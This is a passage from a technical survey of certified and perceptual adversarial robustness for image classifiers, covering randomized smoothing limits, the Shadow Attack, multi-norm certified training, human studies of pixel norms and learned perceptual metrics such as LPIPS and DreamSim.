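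Cohen and colleagues also prove that for every perturbation longer than $R$, some base classifier has the same two probabilities but a smoothed prediction that changes under that perturbation. The certificate therefore covers exactly the L2 ball of radius $R$. Converting it to L∞ or L1 can certify only a ball that fits inside this one, because a larger L∞ ball has corners outside it and a larger L1 ball has tips outside it. Certifying a larger radius in those norms requires different noise or more information about the classifier.

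### Other kinds of noise

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise might give equally natural guarantees in other norms. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) confirmed this for L1 with uniform noise, which adds to each value a random number between $-b$ and $b$. If the right class has probability $p_A$, the paper's general L1 formula gives a radius of $2b(p_A-\tfrac12)$, because moving one value by $s$ pushes only a fraction $s/2b$ of the noisy copies outside the range they covered before. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the probability is 0.99, the radius is 0.85, whatever the size of the image.

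On ImageNet, uniform noise gave a certified accuracy of 49% at an L1 radius of 1 and 25% at a radius of 4. The previous method, which used Laplace noise, reached 40% and 14%. A training method that rewards stable predictions under noise raised certified accuracy at radius 4 to 39%. On CIFAR-10, the best result at radius 4 was 33%, even though that radius is only a third of the usual L1 budget.

Three papers from early 2020 found obstacles to randomized smoothing for L∞. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider a base classifier that depends only on the sum of an image's $d$ values, with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each value. The noise largely cancels out in the sum, so the sum's standard deviation is only $\sigma\sqrt d$. An attacker who adds $\epsilon$ to every value shifts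 the sum by $\epsilon d$. On a 224 by 224 color photograph with $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise typically changes the sum by about 194, while adding 0.003 to every value changes it by more than 450.

From this example they derive a limit on the L∞ radius that any such noise can certify:

$$r_\infty \le \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

For noise of strength 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the limit on ImageNet is 2.3/255. Gaussian noise certifies 0.76/255, so no independent noise of that strength can do much more than three times as well. On CIFAR-10 the limit is 16/255, so the result does not rule out certifying the usual 8/255.

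Uniform noise works very well for L1 but is far worse than Gaussian noise for L∞, even though it fills a cube, the shape of an L∞ ball. Kumar and colleagues show that uniform noise on $[-b, b]^d$ can certify an L∞ radius of at most $2b/d$, which is about 0.14/255 on CIFAR-10 when the noise has standard deviation 0.5.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. If a noise distribution is to protect every possible base classifier, no classifier may be able to tell the noise from the same noise shifted by an allowed perturbation. Otherwise that classifier could serve as the base and change its answer. The noise must therefore be wide in the direction of every allowed perturbation. An L∞ ball has corners at an L2 distance of $\epsilon\sqrt d$, and at least $d/2$ perturbations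 about that long lie at right angles to one another. In four dimensions, for example, the patterns $(1,1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,1,-1)$, $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,-1,1)$ do. Since the noise must be wide in all these directions at once, its average variance per pixel is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon^2 d}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two highest class probabilities at which the guarantee starts to apply.

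Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually overwhelm the image as the dimension $d$ grows, and that dividing the L2 radius by $\sqrt d$ is almost the best a defender can do. Their bound supports this for the rate at which the noise grows with $d$, but it is too loose to establish much at actual image sizes. For an L∞ radius of 4/255 on a 224 by 224 photograph and a gap of 0.98, the bound requires a standard deviation of only 0.03, while Gaussian noise needs 2.6. They did not try to find the best constants.

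Yang and colleagues object that needing large noise is only indirect evidence, because a classifier might still work well under it. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images do tolerate more noise. If an image has four times as many pixels in each direction but no new detail, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. The defender can then use four times as much noise, which cancels the loss from dividing by $\sqrt d$. Higher resolution alone therefore need not shrink the L∞ radius, although it does not help enlarge it.

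Yang and colleagues proved that, in high dimension, no smoothing method that uses only the base classifier's label probabilities can certify useful accuracy beyond an L∞ radius of order $1/\sqrt d$, even if it chooses different noise for each input. To exceed this limit, a smoothing method would need more information about the base classifier.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) states that high dimension weakens L2 certificates too. It cites an upper bound on the L2 radius of $5/\sqrt d$ times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. But for Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel, the radius of that ball grows like $\sigma\sqrt d$. The bound is then roughly $5\sigma$ in any dimension, so it does not show that L2 certificates weaken with dimension as L∞ certificates do.

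### Large certificates for wrong labels

An attacker can also leave the certified ball altogether. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, look for an altered image that resembles the original, gets a wrong label, and gets a large certificate for that label. Their Shadow Attack puts no limit on the norm of the perturbation. For a wrong class $\bar y$, it looks for the perturbation that achieves

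$$\min_\delta\; \Big[L_{\bar y}(x+\delta) + w_1 T(\delta) + w_2 M(\delta) + w_3 D(\delta)\Big].$$

The loss $L_{\bar y}$ is low when the network scores the wrong class above the others, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ weight the penalties. The penalty $T$ grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the perturbation smooth. $M$ limits the average change in each colour channel, and $D$ penalizes changes that differ between red, green and blue. The resulting perturbation mostly lightens and darkens the image gently, like a shadow. To obtain a large certificate, the attack averages $L_{\bar y}$ over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that nearly all of them get the same wrong label.

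On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. A stricter version, which changes all three colour channels equally, succeeded on 98.5%. The table compares average certified radii in L2.

| Dataset | Noise | Unaltered images | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
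| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images get larger certificates on average, which is true at every noise level on CIFAR-10 but only at the lowest on ImageNet. To save computation, they tried only ten target classes per ImageNet photograph, so trying more might have given better results. Their only evidence that the changes are hard to see is a set of sample pictures.

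None of this contradicts the theorem. The certificate covers a ball around the image that the classifier receives, and the classifier does give the same answer throughout that ball, but the original image lies outside it. The theorem does not guarantee that the answer is right or that the received image is unaltered.

The theorem also implies a minimum size for the shadow. If the original and the altered image have certificates for different labels, their balls cannot overlap, so the perturbation must be at least as long as the sum of the two radii. For the average CIFAR-10 radii at noise 0.5, that is 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12, more than twice the usual L2 budget, but darkening every value by 0.02, about five colour levels, is a change of that size. On a 224 by 224 photograph, the corresponding sum is 0.99, which is less than one colour level per value when spread evenly. A uniform change that faint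 would rarely fool a classifier, but a smooth change can be made much larger before anyone notices it.

Certified accuracy on a test set is therefore still meaningful, because the test images are known to be genuine and correctly labelled. But a system that accepts an incoming image because its certificate is large has no assurance that the image is genuine. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) also points out that certification cannot distinguish clean images from adversarial ones, and adds that certificates can help an attacker. Its attack uses certificates to search for the smallest successful perturbation. The attack found smaller perturbations 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size by over 10%.

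The Shadow Attack also works against a certificate in L∞. Interval bound propagation takes the range of values each pixel can have within the budget and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, up to the class scores. If the lower end of one class's range is above the upper end of every other's, no change within the budget can alter the predicted class. The ranges are often too wide because the method ignores how units depend on one another. For example, if two inputs can each vary by ±0.1, their sum and their difference can each vary by ±0.2. Adding the sum to the difference gives twice the first input, which can vary by only ±0.2, but the method computes ±0.4.

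Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks that earlier researchers had trained with CROWN-IBP, a method of this kind. At a budget of 8/255, the small networks gave 28% of unaltered images the right label with a certificate, and 33% of the attacked images a wrong label with a certificate. At 2/255 the figures were 42% and 46%. (The paper's text puts the last one at roughly 15%, which does not fit its own table.)

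### From two norms to all of them

Certificates in two norms can cover a region much larger than the two balls combined. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p \geq 1$*, start with a classifier whose scores are affine (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). If such a classifier is robust in an L1 ball and an L∞ ball, it is also robust in their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of points from the two balls, because mixing L1 and L∞ perturbations doesn't help an attacker.

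For example, the L1 attacker might whiten four black pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, and the L∞ attacker might raise every value by 8/255. The perturbation halfway between these has an L1 size of 54 and an L∞ size of 0.52, both far above the usual budgets. But it cannot change the prediction of an affine classifier that is robust to both attackers.

Croce and Hein calculate exactly how large an $L_p$ ball fits inside the hull. For $\epsilon_\infty < \epsilon_1 < d\,\epsilon_\infty$, its radius is

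$$\frac{\epsilon_1}{\big(\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^q\big)^{1/q}}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$. With budgets of 12 in L1 and 8/255 in L∞, the ratio is 382.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. For L2, where $q=2$, this gives

$$\frac{12}{\sqrt{382.5-0.5+0.25}} = \frac{12}{\sqrt{382.25}} \approx 0.61.$$

The number under the root comes from the affine classifier that is hardest to protect, which gives equal weight to 382 input values, half that weight to one more, and none to the rest.

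The L1 ball alone guarantees an L2 radius of $12/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.217$, and adding the L∞ ball without taking the convex hull raises it only to 0.218. Taking the hull nearly triples the radius, to above the customary L2 budget of 0.5. The hull's radius does not depend on $d$, while the other two shrink as the image grows. It also agrees with the approximate rule $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$ for linear classifiers.

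A network built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, divides the input space into regions and is affine only within each one. The hull argument therefore holds up to the edge of the region that contains the image. Croce and Hein measure the distance from the image to the nearest edge of its region and to the nearest decision boundary, in both L1 and L∞. They put the smaller distance in each norm into the formula.

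In ordinary networks these regions are too small to give a useful guarantee. Croce and Hein's training method, MMR-Universal, enlarges them. For each nearby edge or decision boundary at a distance $r$, it adds a penalty of $\max(0,\,1-r/\gamma)$ to the loss, with a separate target distance $\gamma$ for L1 and for L∞. The penalty is zero once $r$ reaches $\gamma$.

They then used existing verification tools to certify the networks in all three norms. The table compares MMR-Universal with adversarial training on all three norms. The MNIST budgets are 1 in L1, 0.3 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞, and the CIFAR-10 budgets are 2, 0.1 and 2/255.

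| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | Union, under attack | Union, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.2% | 95.1% | 0% |
| MNIST | MMR-Universal | 97.0% | 87.6% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 64.6% | 42.9% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MMR-Universal | 53.0% | 36.2% | 35.4% |

The true union accuracy lies between the last two columns. For MMR-Universal on CIFAR-10, these are less than a point apart, so there is little uncertainty. The adversarially trained networks withstood more attacks and may well be more robust, but the tools could not prove robustness for a single image. The certified CIFAR-10 network also loses over 11 points of accuracy on unaltered images, at perturbation budgets between a sixth and a quarter of the usual ones.

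### Certified training in several norms

Jiang, Cheung and Singh present CURE in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*. CURE uses larger L2 and L∞ budgets on CIFAR-10. They describe it as the first deterministic framework for certified training in several norms, although MMR-Universal had already produced networks with such certificates.

CURE combines an attack with interval bounds. Bounds over the whole L∞ ball would be very wide, so the trainer first searches for an adversarial example in a slightly smaller ball, then propagates a small box around that example. For L2, the trainer searches an L2 ball but again propagates a box. In both cases the loss is

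$$\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{\,\overline{o}_i-\underline{o}_y}\Big),$$

where $\overline{o}_i$ is the upper bound on the score of a wrong class and $\underline{o}_y$ the lower bound on the score of the right one. Training on the small box does not itself prove anything about the full ball, so a separate verifier checks the finished network.

The simplest versions train on a weighted sum of the L2 and L∞ losses, on the larger of the two, or on one norm for each half of a batch. The fuller version adds bound alignment, which penalizes differences between the two norms' patterns of score bounds on images already certified in one norm, so that improving robustness in one norm reduces it less in the other. It also adds the useful part of an ordinary training update, an idea taken from RAMP. A fine-tuning version starts with a network certified in L∞ and needs a fifth as many epochs.

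The table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 8/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 1 in L1.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| L2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| CURE, one norm per half-batch | 53.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% | 34.6% | 24.0% |
| CURE, full version | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
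| CURE, fine-tuned | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

Certified union accuracy rises from 38.5% with L∞ training to 70.5% on MNIST, from 3.5% to 29.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 12.9% to 23.5% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The figures in the paper's abstract, 32.0%, 25.8% and 10.6%, are the gains in percentage points, not the accuracies reached.

The L1 budget of 1 is a twelfth of the usual one on CIFAR-10. CURE does not train on L1, because L1 bounds are looser and the tools for them are less developed. The hull argument would not supply the L2 guarantee at these budgets either, since $\sqrt{1\times 8/255}$ is only about 0.18. RAMP's union accuracy under attack was much higher, even with an L1 budget of 12, but it has not been proven.

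Jiang and colleagues also certified their CIFAR-10 networks against small geometric changes, such as rotations of up to 10 degrees. Averaged over three combinations of changes, certified accuracy was 28.1% after L∞ training, 12.2% after L2 training and 34.9% for the version of CURE that adds the two losses. The L2 average is probably low mainly because the verifier's bounds are loose. The verifier certified 36.6% of images against rotations of up to 10 degrees but none against rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with a slight shear, and the network is unlikely to fail on every image.

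All these CURE networks have only seven layers. Full certification was not feasible for BERT, a 2018 language model, so the evaluation used two attacks that replace words in film reviews instead. Accuracy under these attacks was 28.4% and 17.6% with CURE, compared with 16.8% and 9.4% after L∞ training.

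## Pixel distance and human judgement

A certificate guarantees that a classifier gives the same answer for every image in a ball. That answer can be right for all of them only if they belong to the same class, and for photographs and handwriting the class is whatever a person would call the image. Using a budget in a pixel norm therefore means assuming that people would give the same name to every image within it. Studies with volunteers have found that this assumption can fail.

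### Near in a norm and alike to the eye

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, split the assumption that Lp distance matches perceived similarity into two parts. A small distance is necessary for similarity if all images that look alike are close in the norm, and sufficient if all images that are close in the norm look alike. If it is not necessary, an attacker can make harmless-looking changes that exceed the distance limit used in training, so the training does not cover them. If it is not sufficient, training may teach a network to give answers that no person would give.

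People overlook small rotations and shifts even when these produce a large pixel distance, so a small distance is not necessary for two images to look alike. To test whether it is sufficient, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered images. A second saw adversarial examples that fool the networks of Mądry and colleagues but were meant to look the same to a person. The third saw images with perturbations of about the same size that were meant to mislead people as well.

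For L0, a member of the team edited 75 MNIST digits by hand, changing an average of about 35 of the 784 pixels in each. For L2 and L∞, the team used gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs, keeping SSIM, a standard score of how similar two images are in structure, high for the second group and low for the third. The table gives the share of answers that matched the true label.

| Norm and images | Size of change | Unaltered | Meant to look the same | Meant to mislead people |
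|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The result is clearest on MNIST, where people were almost as confident about the edited digits (4.2 on a five-point scale) as about the originals (4.5), so they were evidently reading a different digit. On the photographs, confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that many people could not make out the picture.

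The CIFAR-10 results are less informative about the budgets in common use. The L2 perturbations were 12 times the customary budget of 0.5, a size Sharif and colleagues chose because they had found no accepted limit. The L∞ perturbations were about three times the customary 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people with smaller changes. They also measured similarity only through the labels, so the study does not establish whether people would notice a change that does not alter the label.

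SSIM would not be a safe replacement for the norms. It scored a photograph of a horse and a slightly transformed copy at only 0.36 out of 1, but scored photographs of two different animals at 0.89. One of those two photographs scored only 0.77 against a noisy copy of itself.

Combining several metrics does not automatically help either. An attacker who must stay close in both of two metrics still cannot make a harmless change that one of them excludes. If closeness in either metric is enough, the attacker can still use any misleading image that one of them admits.

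### Changes that a classifier should not ignore

Most research on adversarial examples concerns oversensitivity, where a classifier changes its answer although the true class is the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, study the opposite error. Let $\mathcal O(x)$ be the label that people give to an image $x$, and suppose that the classifier $f$ gets $x$ right. An invariance-based adversarial example is an image $x^*$ with

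$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad \mathcal O(x^*)\neq\mathcal O(x),\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\epsilon.$$

The classifier gives the same answer even though the class has changed. In a follow-up paper, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) add that people must still recognise $x^*$ as a member of some class, so an unreadable smudge does not count.

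Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 makes an MNIST network robust to L∞ noise, but it can also easily erase changes that alter which digit a person sees. Suppose an attacker turns one digit into another by adding a stroke in a grey of 0.4. A person reads the new digit, but rounding makes the stroke black, like the background, before the network processes the image. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become identical after rounding.

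A classifier can make both kinds of error on the same task. Jacobsen and colleagues consider a classifier that tells apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. It measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the dimensions, and it classifies random test points almost perfectly. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing only the ten ignored values, and the classifier still assigns it to the inner sphere. The attacker can also take a point on the outer sphere, shrink the other 490 values and increase the ten to compensate. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier changes its answer. The usual robustness test would find the errors on the outer sphere but miss those on the inner one.

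To create such examples on MNIST, the researchers searched for the smallest change that turns one digit into another, without using any particular classifier. The L0 attack on an image of an 8 works as follows.

1. Take all training images of other digits, and rotate each by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to six pixels, and stretch or slant it slightly.
2. Choose the transformed image that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. This might be a 3.
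3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply every possible combination of clusters to the 8. With three clusters there are eight combinations.
5. Use a generative network, which estimates how plausible an image is as a given digit, to choose among the results.

Removing the left side of the 8's loops may be enough to make a 3, so the attack can discard clusters that only adjust the shape. The successful examples changed 26 pixels on average. The simpler L∞ attack moves every pixel towards the chosen image of another digit, by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

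Forty people then labelled the images, mixed with unaltered digits. All of them agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. The published success rates were 55% for the L0 attack and, for the L∞ attack, 21% at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers drew the changes by hand, the L∞ rates rose to 26% and 88%.

The automated rates are probably somewhat too high for the 70% rule. The 2019 text reports that level of agreement on a new label for only 48 of 100 images in L0 and 14 in L∞. The figures of 55 and 21 may include images where a new label was simply the most common answer. The researchers used that looser rule to select images for testing classifiers.

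### More robust networks, less agreement with people

Tramèr and colleagues ran several classifiers on the images whose label had changed. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with the new human label.

| Classifier | L0 | L∞, 0.3 | L∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Network designed for L0 robustness | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 58% | 14% | 18% |
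| Analysis by synthesis, rounded pixels | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| L∞ training, 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| L2 training, 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

All the robust classifiers agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. At an L∞ distance of 0.3, the L∞-trained network and the version of analysis by synthesis with rounded pixels recognised none of the changed digits.

The comparison with undefended networks is less reliable than it looks in the table. The column for L∞ at 0.3 is based on only 21 images, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images. The 2019 paper used a different undefended network, which agreed with people on none of the L∞ images and on 54% of the L0 images, slightly less often than two of the robust classifiers did on L0.

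Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence by training one series of networks on L∞ perturbations, with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and another on L1 perturbations. Larger budgets made the networks more robust in the usual sense but reduced their agreement with people on the changed digits. Even L∞ budgets below 0.1 had some effect. Unlike the robustness, the harm extended beyond the training budget. For example, a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits changed by 0.3 or more.

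A certificate does not prevent this error. Other researchers had proved that one MNIST network classifies at least 87% of test images correctly under every L∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On 50 examples drawn by hand, it matched people's labels on 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

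The proof is correct, since the network's answer does stay the same. But the 87% figure includes every answer that matches the original label, even on images that people now read as another digit. The earlier Shadow Attack defeated the purpose of certificates by leaving the certified ball, whereas these examples stay inside it.

Such a network does well on ordinary test images because MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so ambiguous or faintly altered digits hardly occur in the training or test set. The network can then rely on features that predict the label in this collection but do not define the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and noise of 0.4 hardly affects that number.

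Tramèr and colleagues formalize this with an artificial task. The true class is the sign of a feature $x_1$, which equals $\frac12$ or $-\frac12$. A second feature $x_2$ equals 1 or −1 and, in general, agrees with the class only slightly more often than chance. Suppose cleaning the dataset has raised this agreement to 95%. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ then has a robust accuracy of about 95% under L∞ perturbations of up to 0.99, even though a perturbation just above 0.5 can reverse the true class.

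Varied training data helps somewhat. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted MNIST digits slightly before adding noise. This made it harder for networks to become robust at large perturbation budgets and brought their labels closer to human ones. Even so, the labels from networks trained on large perturbations matched human labels less often than those from an undefended network.

### No budget repairs the wrong metric

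One might hope to find a budget large enough to include all harmless changes and small enough to exclude all changes of class. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the smallest change that gives it another recognisable class has size

$$\epsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : \mathcal O(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\},$$

where $\bot$ stands for an image that people cannot label. If some harmless change is larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, no budget is satisfactory. A smaller budget leaves the harmless change uncovered, and the classifier may react to it. A larger one requires the classifier to ignore a change of class.

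In an example from Jacobsen and colleagues, a nearly invisible perturbation to a photograph of a tennis ball has an L2 size of 24.3, while replacing the ball with a strawberry changes the photograph by only 23.2. Any L2 limit that allows the first change also allows the second. Setting a separate limit for each image, which Sharif and colleagues suggest considering, would not solve this, because both changes start from the same photograph.

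Current defences for photographs seldom reach this point. Researchers usually test ImageNet-size photographs at L2 budgets of 2 or 3, far below the size of either change. Tramèr and colleagues say that their trade-off is not yet apparent on such tasks because networks cannot be made robust to large enough perturbations. However, they point to CIFAR-10 defences designed for an L∞ budget of 32/255, at which earlier work had found perturbations that turn one class into another. More defences may reach such budgets as training improves.

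The alternative is a metric that better matches human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. A defender who had one could classify every image correctly by keeping a single labelled example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

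This requirement is very strict, because every 4 would have to be closer to every other 4, in any handwriting, than to any 9. A defender who only wants to cover small changes needs much less, so the proof does not rule out a metric that is good enough for that purpose.

### Distances computed from a network's features

A natural candidate is a distance based on the features that a trained network computes. The best known is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, 2018). *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses a version of LPIPS without the extra weights fitted to human judgements.

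To compare two images, LPIPS runs both through a convolutional network and records the outputs of its layers. Each layer gives a list of numbers, one per channel, for each position in the image. LPIPS scales each list to an L2 length of 1, so only the relative sizes of the channel outputs affect the distance. If two channels have outputs of 3 and 4 in one image and 6 and 8 in the other, both lists become (0.6, 0.8), and the distance at that position is zero. Outputs of 4 and 3 become (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.28 away from (0.6, 0.8).

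Let $\hat g_l(x)$ be the scaled outputs of layer $l$, which has $w_l$ by $h_l$ positions. LPIPS divides by the square root of the number of positions, joins the layers into one long vector and takes the ordinary Euclidean distance:

$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),\qquad d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2.$$

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS against people's ability to notice a change. Participants saw two images for one second each, with a quarter of a second between them, and said whether they were the same. The 2,800 pairs came from seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, including attacks bounded by LPIPS. With features from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the average LPIPS distance for an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed the change. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS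 matched people's responses better than L2 did. These are averages over many images, so LPIPS could still be badly wrong about a particular image.

Attacking within an LPIPS budget is harder than within a norm ball, because the shape of the allowed set depends on the network. For a small step $\delta$, the change in the features is about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each feature responds to each pixel value. The steepest direction is then

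$$(J^\top J)^{-1}\nabla L,$$

with $\nabla L$ the gradient of the loss. Suppose that two pixel values have equal gradients, but the first affects one feature ten times as strongly as the second affects another. The best step changes the second value 100 times as much as the first. The attacker thus puts most of the change where the features respond least.

The first of two attacks by Laidlaw and colleagues approximates this step and returns to the budget whenever it has gone too far. Their second and stronger one, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, maximises

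$$L(x') - \lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,x')-\epsilon\big),$$

so nothing is deducted inside the budget, and outside it the deduction grows with the distance. The attack adjusts $\lambda$ until it finds an adversarial example within the budget.

Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack in the usual training loop. The distance can come from a fixed AlexNet or from the classifier itself, in which case the metric changes as training proceeds.

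### Accuracy on attacks not used in training

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-50 networks. The L∞ attack has a budget of 8/255, and the L2 attack has a budget of 1. StAdv displaces pixels smoothly, and ReColorAdv changes colours. "Union" covers these four attacks, and the last column is for the Lagrangian attack with distances computed using AlexNet.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPIPS attack |
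|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| All four, most damaging | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own features | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Perceptual training used none of the four attacks, yet it did at least as well against their union as training on all four, and it took about a quarter of the time. Its weakness was against L∞ attacks, where the two networks were about 19 and 20 points less accurate than with L∞ training. Using AlexNet's features gave the highest union accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by over ten points.

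On 100 ImageNet classes, where the researchers added an attack on JPEG coefficients, the best perceptually trained network had a union accuracy of 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training. The researchers base their claim to have more than doubled the next best result on these figures. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it omits training on the most damaging of all the attacks, which required too much computation at this scale.

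Laidlaw and colleagues explain the transfer by comparing the sizes of attacks under each metric. Attacks that people find about equally noticeable can have very different L2 or L∞ sizes, so a norm ball large enough for all of them would be too large to train on. The LPIPS distances of these attacks are much more alike, so one moderate budget covers most of them.

None of the networks was robust in LPIPS itself. The Lagrangian attack reduced the best one to 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet classes. Perceptual training therefore improved robustness to the other attacks far more than to attacks in LPIPS, the distance it was designed around.

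### Attacks on the distance itself

A learned distance comes from a neural network, and an attacker can fool that network too. An attacker might find a conspicuous change that fits inside the budget because it hardly affects the network's features. A change too faint for people to notice might also alter the features enough to fall outside the budget, and perceptual training would not cover it.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, measured how easily small pixel changes disrupt perceptual metrics. They used the NIGHTS dataset, in which people chose which of two images was more similar to a reference image. A metric is correct if it gives the chosen image the smaller distance to the reference. The attacker changes only the reference image.

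DreamSim is a leading metric that combines three vision transformers and was tuned on human judgements of similarity. In tests by Croce and colleagues, it matched people's choices 96.2% of the time, but only 0.5% of the time under L∞ perturbations of at most 4/255. Random guessing would give 50%, so the attacker could reverse almost every comparison. They also cite earlier work that found another metric, LPIPS, to be fragile.

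The human study by Laidlaw and colleagues included images made by attacks that search for weaknesses in LPIPS, and LPIPS distance still tracked what people noticed. This is some evidence against the first danger, that a conspicuous change could fit inside the budget. The study does not address the second danger, that a faint change could have a large LPIPS distance, because none of its attacks tried to produce such a change.

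Another reply is to make the distance robust. R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to LPIPS. LipSim uses a network whose output can never change by more than its input does in L2, which allows certificates. Croce and colleagues instead start with CLIP, a network trained to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers, and measure distance by the angle between the lists for two images. One of their training methods, FARE, needs no labels. It minimises

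$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2,$$

so that the new network $\phi$ gives a perturbed image nearly the same list as the original network gave the unaltered one. Another method, TeCoA, trains on perturbed ImageNet photographs with their labels. The table gives agreement with people on NIGHTS.

| Metric | Unaltered | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
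| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| CLIP, ordinary | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
| CLIP with FARE, then tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% |

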